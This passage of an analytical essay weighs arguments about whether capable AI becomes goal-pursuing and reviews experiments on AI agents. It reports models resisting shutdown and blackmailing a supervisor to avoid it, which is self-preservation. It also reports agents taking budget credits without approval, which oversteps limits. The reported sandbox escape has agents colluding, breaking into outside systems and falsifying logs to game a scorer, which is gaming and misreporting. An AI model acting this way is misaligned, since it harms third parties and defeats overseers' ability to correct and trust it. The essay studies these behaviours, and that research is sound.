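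Drexler uses the model to answer two arguments that general agents are more or less unavoidable. The first is that an AI system that improves itself would almost certainly become a general agent. He replies that people improve AI through research and development, which already consists of many separate tasks, and that they can automate these tasks without building a system that rewrites itself. The second is that general agents would be too valuable to resist. He replies that customers value what a system does for them, how reliably it does it and how much it costs. Military and economic competition increase demand for good services, but do not in themselves require a system with open-ended aims of its own.

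Drexler then uses the orthogonality thesis against the usual argument. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a superintelligent system can have a goal that is limited in scope and time. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives. The task would be just as limited if the system were far more intelligent. Broad knowledge doesn't require broad aims either, as a good translator needs to understand sport, chemistry and human motives just to get a sentence right. Pursuing long-term resources while translating would only waste effort. Drexler expects that engineers who train systems to be efficient can suppress such actions, and even the planning that would lead to them.

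This is a good argument against treating wide-ranging goals as a consequence of intelligence. But the orthogonality thesis supports only the possibility of superintelligent systems with limited goals, just as it supports only the possibility of paperclip maximisers. Drexler's case also depends on practical work dividing into limited tasks. He argues that it does, because people need services without undue cost or delay. These limits on cost and time also apply to consulting users, choosing a suitable system, supplying it with resources, checking its work and upgrading it. He finds it hard to think of any limited human goal that people could achieve more easily in some other way.

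AI Impacts takes nearly the opposite view, that the known ways of defining goals to produce very constrained behaviour are unlikely to yield valuable systems. Translation is a counterexample, since many people find it valuable. The disagreement is more serious for work such as running a company for ten years. Different services could handle the accounts, hiring and advertising, but somebody has to notice when a hiring decision will ruin next year's product. The company may not need a general agent if people do this, but automating it too would require a system whose task is about as broad as the company's goal.

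Drexler expects the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list to arise in a world of services too, but as "tropisms", by analogy with the way a plant grows towards light. Self-driving cars avoid crashing, developers protect useful software from tampering, and services that customers like bring in more money. The economy as a whole therefore tends towards self-preservation, better technology and more resources, although no single system has planned this. We should not expect the economy to behave like an agent with a plan, even if we describe it as having a will, as people sometimes do with ecosystems. For the same reason, AI companies' continued purchases of computers are not evidence that any of their AI systems has the goal of acquiring them.

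### Competition and the ease of adding a goal

Even if services could do all the work, agents might do it more efficiently. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only support human decisions will be less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own. Some customers also want something that is hard to divide into services. For example, an investor may want more money in her account every month, from whatever source, without having to think about it. Drexler himself says people may well build agents with such open-ended goals, and that money-maximisers present particularly difficult problems.

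He argues, though, that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. This is plausible while the rest of the work is slow. Suppose a company takes 51 weeks to design a product, and its directors then take a week to decide whether to sell it. A rival that skipped the directors' decision would save about 2% of the time. But if AI cuts the design work to one day, the directors' decision takes seven of the eight days, and a rival that skipped it could be eight times as fast. The incentive to remove people from a decision can therefore grow as AI speeds up the work around it. Speed matters less where customers or regulators cause most of the delay, since a company gains little from designing a new car every day if people buy one every ten years.

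Excellent services would also make agents easy to build, because someone could connect services that predict and plan to a program with a goal, as in Armstrong's construction. Drexler accepts that such services would lower the barriers to building general agents, and says there is no sharp line between a safe service and an unsafe agent. Because so many people want to build artificial general intelligence, he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. He also warns that services working together could start behaving like an agent without anyone intending it, like the programs that make up Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

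Drexler sees an advantage in services because they could come before agents. By the time somebody built a dangerous agent, people would already have AI systems of comparable ability to help them understand it, monitor it and defend themselves. But if a company can make an agent from its newest model within a few weeks, defenders will have little time to use the same model to prepare.

### Agents already on sale

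Companies already build and sell AI agents. A typical agent is given a task, such as fixing a software bug, and works through many steps, using other programs and checking the results. In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which ethical and safety concerns had reduced demand for agentic systems, and customers mostly wanted systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into text or a picture without trying to change anything in the world. That now looks less likely, because developers have since moved towards agents. She also imagined many vaguely agentic systems that caused few problems. That may still be true of most agents, although developers have already reported some that took unauthorised actions.

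An agent of this kind has a goal, by Dennett's test, while it works on an assignment, and it acts on that goal. Some AI systems therefore satisfy two parts of the agency premise, at least temporarily, because people built them to. This does not mean that intelligence requires goals, since a developer can use the same language model to answer questions in one product and run an agent in another.

Whether an assignment could become a lasting goal is harder to judge. Armstrong imagines an AI in which one part sets tasks and punishes the rest of the system for failing at them, like a gunman with a hostage. He writes that the threatened part would quickly come to share the goals it had to serve if it were anything like a human. Some hostages do come to sympathise with their captors, but this is weak evidence about machines because its relevance depends on how closely they resemble us.

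Armstrong also describes an AI that works towards somebody else's goal for a day because it expects a reward afterwards. Its owners switch it off that evening and start a fresh copy the next morning, so they make progress every day although no copy has the goal for longer than a day. Drexler similarly suggests using a fixed system for many separate problems, with no memory of earlier ones. In such a system, a goal could last beyond one assignment only if it was there at the start or if something carried it over, such as stored notes or further training.

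Customers have reason to want agents that remember, because an agent that keeps notes can continue a project for months without relearning the company's business each morning. A customer can also give an agent a lasting goal directly, by assigning it an open-ended job like the charity's.

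## What AI systems show about capability and goal pursuit

If capability and goal pursuit are separate, researchers should be able to find systems that do less towards a goal than their abilities allow. They can also test whether capable agents adopt means like those on Bostrom's list when those means would help. Researchers have done both, mostly with language models trained to follow instructions and complete tasks. The results can therefore show how agents trained this way behave, but not whether intelligence would produce goals without such training.

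### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This is different from success. A weak chess player who tries her hardest is fully goal-directed in this sense even if she loses, while a strong player who barely looks at the board is not, even if she wins. Their measure is

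GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the average result the model achieves, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average result it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means that the model does no better than chance.

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. With four blocks to choose from, two picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the best two average 17 cm. Suppose model A measures so accurately, when measuring is its only job, that its towers should average 16.8 cm, but they average 15.9 cm. It gains 0.9 cm over random choice when it should gain 1.8 cm, so its score is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. Model B measures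 badly, so its towers should average only 16 cm. If they also average 15.9 cm, its score is 0.9/1.0, or 0.9. The two models build equally tall towers, but B uses nearly all of its ability and A uses about half.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate parts of a job and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of attempts at the whole job with errors of the same size. Besides the tall tower, they asked models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first by only working out the division and then by moving the blocks. In the building version, one action in five failed at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. A final task combined building with measuring. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

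Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and seemed only slightly short of full goal-directedness on the tasks that required measuring. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came close. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement someone else had chosen, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks.

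Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

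These results bear on the action part of the agency premise. A model can have an ability that would serve its assigned goal and still not use it. Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time, so the length of the conversation does not fully explain the gap. Poor planning could explain some of it, although the logs showed that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed.

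However, a model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measure only how hard a model works towards the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be doing what that training rewarded.

The study is also a poor guide to newer systems. It left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies, and many of today's agents use such models. If Soares is right that training on long tasks strengthens persistence, the gap between ability and effort should have narrowed since the study. Repeating the measurement on successive generations of models would test this directly.

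### Picking up a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the inside of a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through mazes to a goal square. It chose worse moves as the mazes became larger and more crowded, but did equally well when the experimenters rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start with the goal. Its behaviour therefore seemed to depend on where the goal was rather than on accidental features of the layout.

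The researchers could also use the model's internal activity to recover a rough map of its own position and the goal's, along with several of its upcoming moves. This is evidence for only some of the internal states that List's account of agency requires, because a state that records the goal square's location does not necessarily encode a preference for being there.

In some mazes, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it always did so and reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the wrong moves it made in these mazes, 75% were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key about two-thirds of the time.

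This resembles the habit that Arbital describes, in which a system acquires something that is usually useful without working out whether it will help. The model's success with the locked door is evidence of possession and action for an assigned goal, but the useless key shows how easily an observer could mistake an attraction to certain objects for means-ends reasoning. A good test of instrumental convergence should therefore include a case where the supposed means does nothing. The maze does not test breadth, because the model could only move up, down, left or right.

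### Models that avoid being shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested self-preservation more directly. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls their experiment the most comprehensive assessment of resistance to shutdown so far. The researchers gave thirteen models maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

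The rates of resistance changed sharply with the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, but fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

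Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive. Its researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. Its reasoning often included the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied perfectly when told to shut down only after finishing the problems.

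Thorstad reports that resistance also disappeared when the DeepMind team told the models they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong final goal of surviving should have resisted more on learning this.

Ambiguous instructions and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations, though. Suppose a father tells his son to finish his homework, and later says that it's time to turn off the lights. If the boy keeps working under the blanket with a torch, unclear priorities may explain why he put the homework first, but he uses the torch because he needs light to write. Similarly, a model that gets round a shutdown script to finish its maths problems keeps itself running as a means of completing its assigned task. This supports the part of the premise about acting on goals, and the part about having them for as long as the task lasts, but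 it isn't evidence of a goal that the model would keep afterwards.

As some people who worry about instrumental convergence would point out, a model doesn't need a lasting goal to resist being shut down. Each new copy could work out that staying on would help with whatever task it had just been given, and resistance would then appear across many unrelated tasks, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But where the goal comes from still matters for safety. If it comes from the prompt, operators may be able to put a limit there too, as they did here. They could not rely on this if the model had a strong goal of its own. Even a limit that prevents one unwanted means may not prevent others that nobody thought to mention.

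Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from Palisade's results. The models weren't about to do any harm, the experiment used only one task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model, Grok 4. But Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance only in runs where the prompt told models to comply. Without that instruction, three of the thirteen models resisted nearly every time.

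Agents have also gone outside the rules of a game. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes agents that played against the strong chess program Stockfish and sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially after the experimenters told them that they could not win by normal play. Unlike an ordinary chess program, these agents played through a computer that also let them change the board, so their wider range of actions came from the tools that people had connected to them.

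### Shortcuts in ordinary work

A sudden shutdown announcement in the middle of easy sums is strange, and a model may reasonably take it for a puzzle. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) wanted the tests in *Instrumental Choices* to resemble ordinary office work. They object that earlier tests of instrumental goals, including the 2025 benchmark in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, often cover only one kind of behaviour or put the model under special pressure.

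Each of the seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep online services running although its team is short of credits. It can ask for a larger budget or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts include disabling the controls that are about to switch off a computer and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

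The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The other eight models together did so in 2.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The version of the task also made a large difference:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
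| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The useless shortcut provides the comparison that the maze experiment showed was needed. When the agents had permission to take the shortcut, they took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. Its usefulness therefore seems to be part of the reason they took it, which is good evidence for the action part of the agency premise. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but leaving them no permitted way to succeed raised the number of times they took the shortcut from 4 to 37.

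Most agents still did not take the shortcut when it was the only way to finish. Some may have lacked the skill, since the blocked version also tests whether an agent can get round the obstacle. Others seem to have declined to use it. When the official route for the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported how many credits were missing and left the task unfinished. It behaved like Thorstad outside the bank, which illustrates why Goal Pursuit does not follow from the usefulness of a means.

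Ignorance of the rules explains few of the violations. An audit confirmed that the agent used a shortcut to complete its task in 83 of the 86 runs. In 74 of these it had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits before it acted. In a smaller follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and an approved way to report that the work was blocked had the same effect.

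These results don't show a simple relation between capability and this sort of behaviour. In Palisade's experiment, the three most capable models resisted shutdown most. In the office tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the strongest models tested but never took a shortcut, while the smaller of the two Gemini models took slightly more than the larger. Plausibly, greater ability helps an agent notice a useful means, while its training largely determines whether it will break a rule to use it. Neither experiment was designed to separate those two influences.

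The office tasks were also short, and no real person stood to lose anything. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of risk in ordinary use. They found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. They also found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly suspected it was being tested, though a model might suspect this without mentioning it.

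### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents had far more time and many more options, which nobody had intended. OpenAI was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can exploit software weaknesses. The agents broke out of the controls meant to isolate them and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

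The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

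Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the scorer worked. METR concluded in August that they were more interested in understanding the scorer than in finding the test's answers, which is how Fortune (2026) had described their aim in July. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

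Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. They sought information, access to more computers and help from one another because they thought these would help them pass. These means resemble the resources and better information on Bostrom's list. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they did so to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Like the office agents, many of these agents had no legitimate way to succeed.

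The incident is relevant to every part of the agency premise, at least for the length of an assignment. The agents had a goal by Dennett's test, because assuming they wanted a passing mark helps predict what they did. They acted on it for days and changed their plans when an attempt failed. They also had a considerable breadth of options, some of which they gained by getting past the controls. A safety argument that relies on limiting an agent's options therefore has to account for agents that look for more.

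The models' goal is less clear. OpenAI first said they were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as quoted by Fortune. In August, it described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". These descriptions could both be right. The assigned task was to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. An agent that aimed mainly for a high score would be pursuing a slightly different goal, like the imagined travel program that tries to earn the highest score from the engineers' software. In most tests nobody would notice the difference, but it becomes obvious when the agent can't do the task but can still get a high score.

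Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score or survival would not have done this. Agents acting as recruiters sometimes pressured those with little budget left. According to METR, agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was unethical and outside their task, partly because they expected the research to be broadly useful and partly from a general inclination to help their peers. A mix of habits may explain this behaviour better than any single final goal.

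The 1,200 agents that used the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and METR's data cover only agents that joined the board. But among 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Contact with other agents seems to have had a large effect, which tests on single agents would miss.

METR had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but METR mentions OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If so, the behaviour was present in training before the evaluation began. OpenAI called the main model involved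 the "highly-persistent internal model", and developers deliberately train models to persist in assigned tasks. The incident is therefore strong evidence that such training can produce agents that seek harmful means no one requested, but weak evidence about what an equally intelligent system would do without that training.

### When nobody assigns a goal

We would learn more about whether a model has goals of its own from experiments in which it has no task to protect. In a test by Anthropic, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most models still resorted to blackmail in a version where they had no explicit goal and the replacement system would have the same priorities.

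This result is harder to explain as the pursuit of an assigned task. The experimenters suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and distrust of the set-up. Language models are also trained on many stories in which a threatened character fights back. If a model is continuing such a story, its behaviour could be dangerous without being a means to any final goal.

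Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect each other. According to Fortune (April 2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had previously worked well together. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Keeping another model running does not obviously help a model achieve anything else, so instrumental convergence is a poor explanation unless the model expected something in return. However, Google DeepMind researchers found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts left out language that stressed goals, and that businesses hardly ever use such language.

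Researchers have also asked models to choose goals for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August, Perszyk and co-authors, 2026) compared five models with people. The people explored gradually and differed from one another in their choices. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This gives little support to the idea that models bring varied aims of their own to a task, although a preference for one reliable solution could itself be a stable tendency produced by training. The experimenters also instructed the models to choose a goal.

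A better test of whether capability alone brings goals would compare two equally capable systems. Developers would train one to complete long tasks and the other only to answer questions, then give both the same tools, time and opportunities to gather resources. If the question-answering system also gathered resources that no question required, the case that capability brings goals would be much stronger. The comparison would be hard to arrange because training on long tasks is one of the main ways developers make systems more capable.
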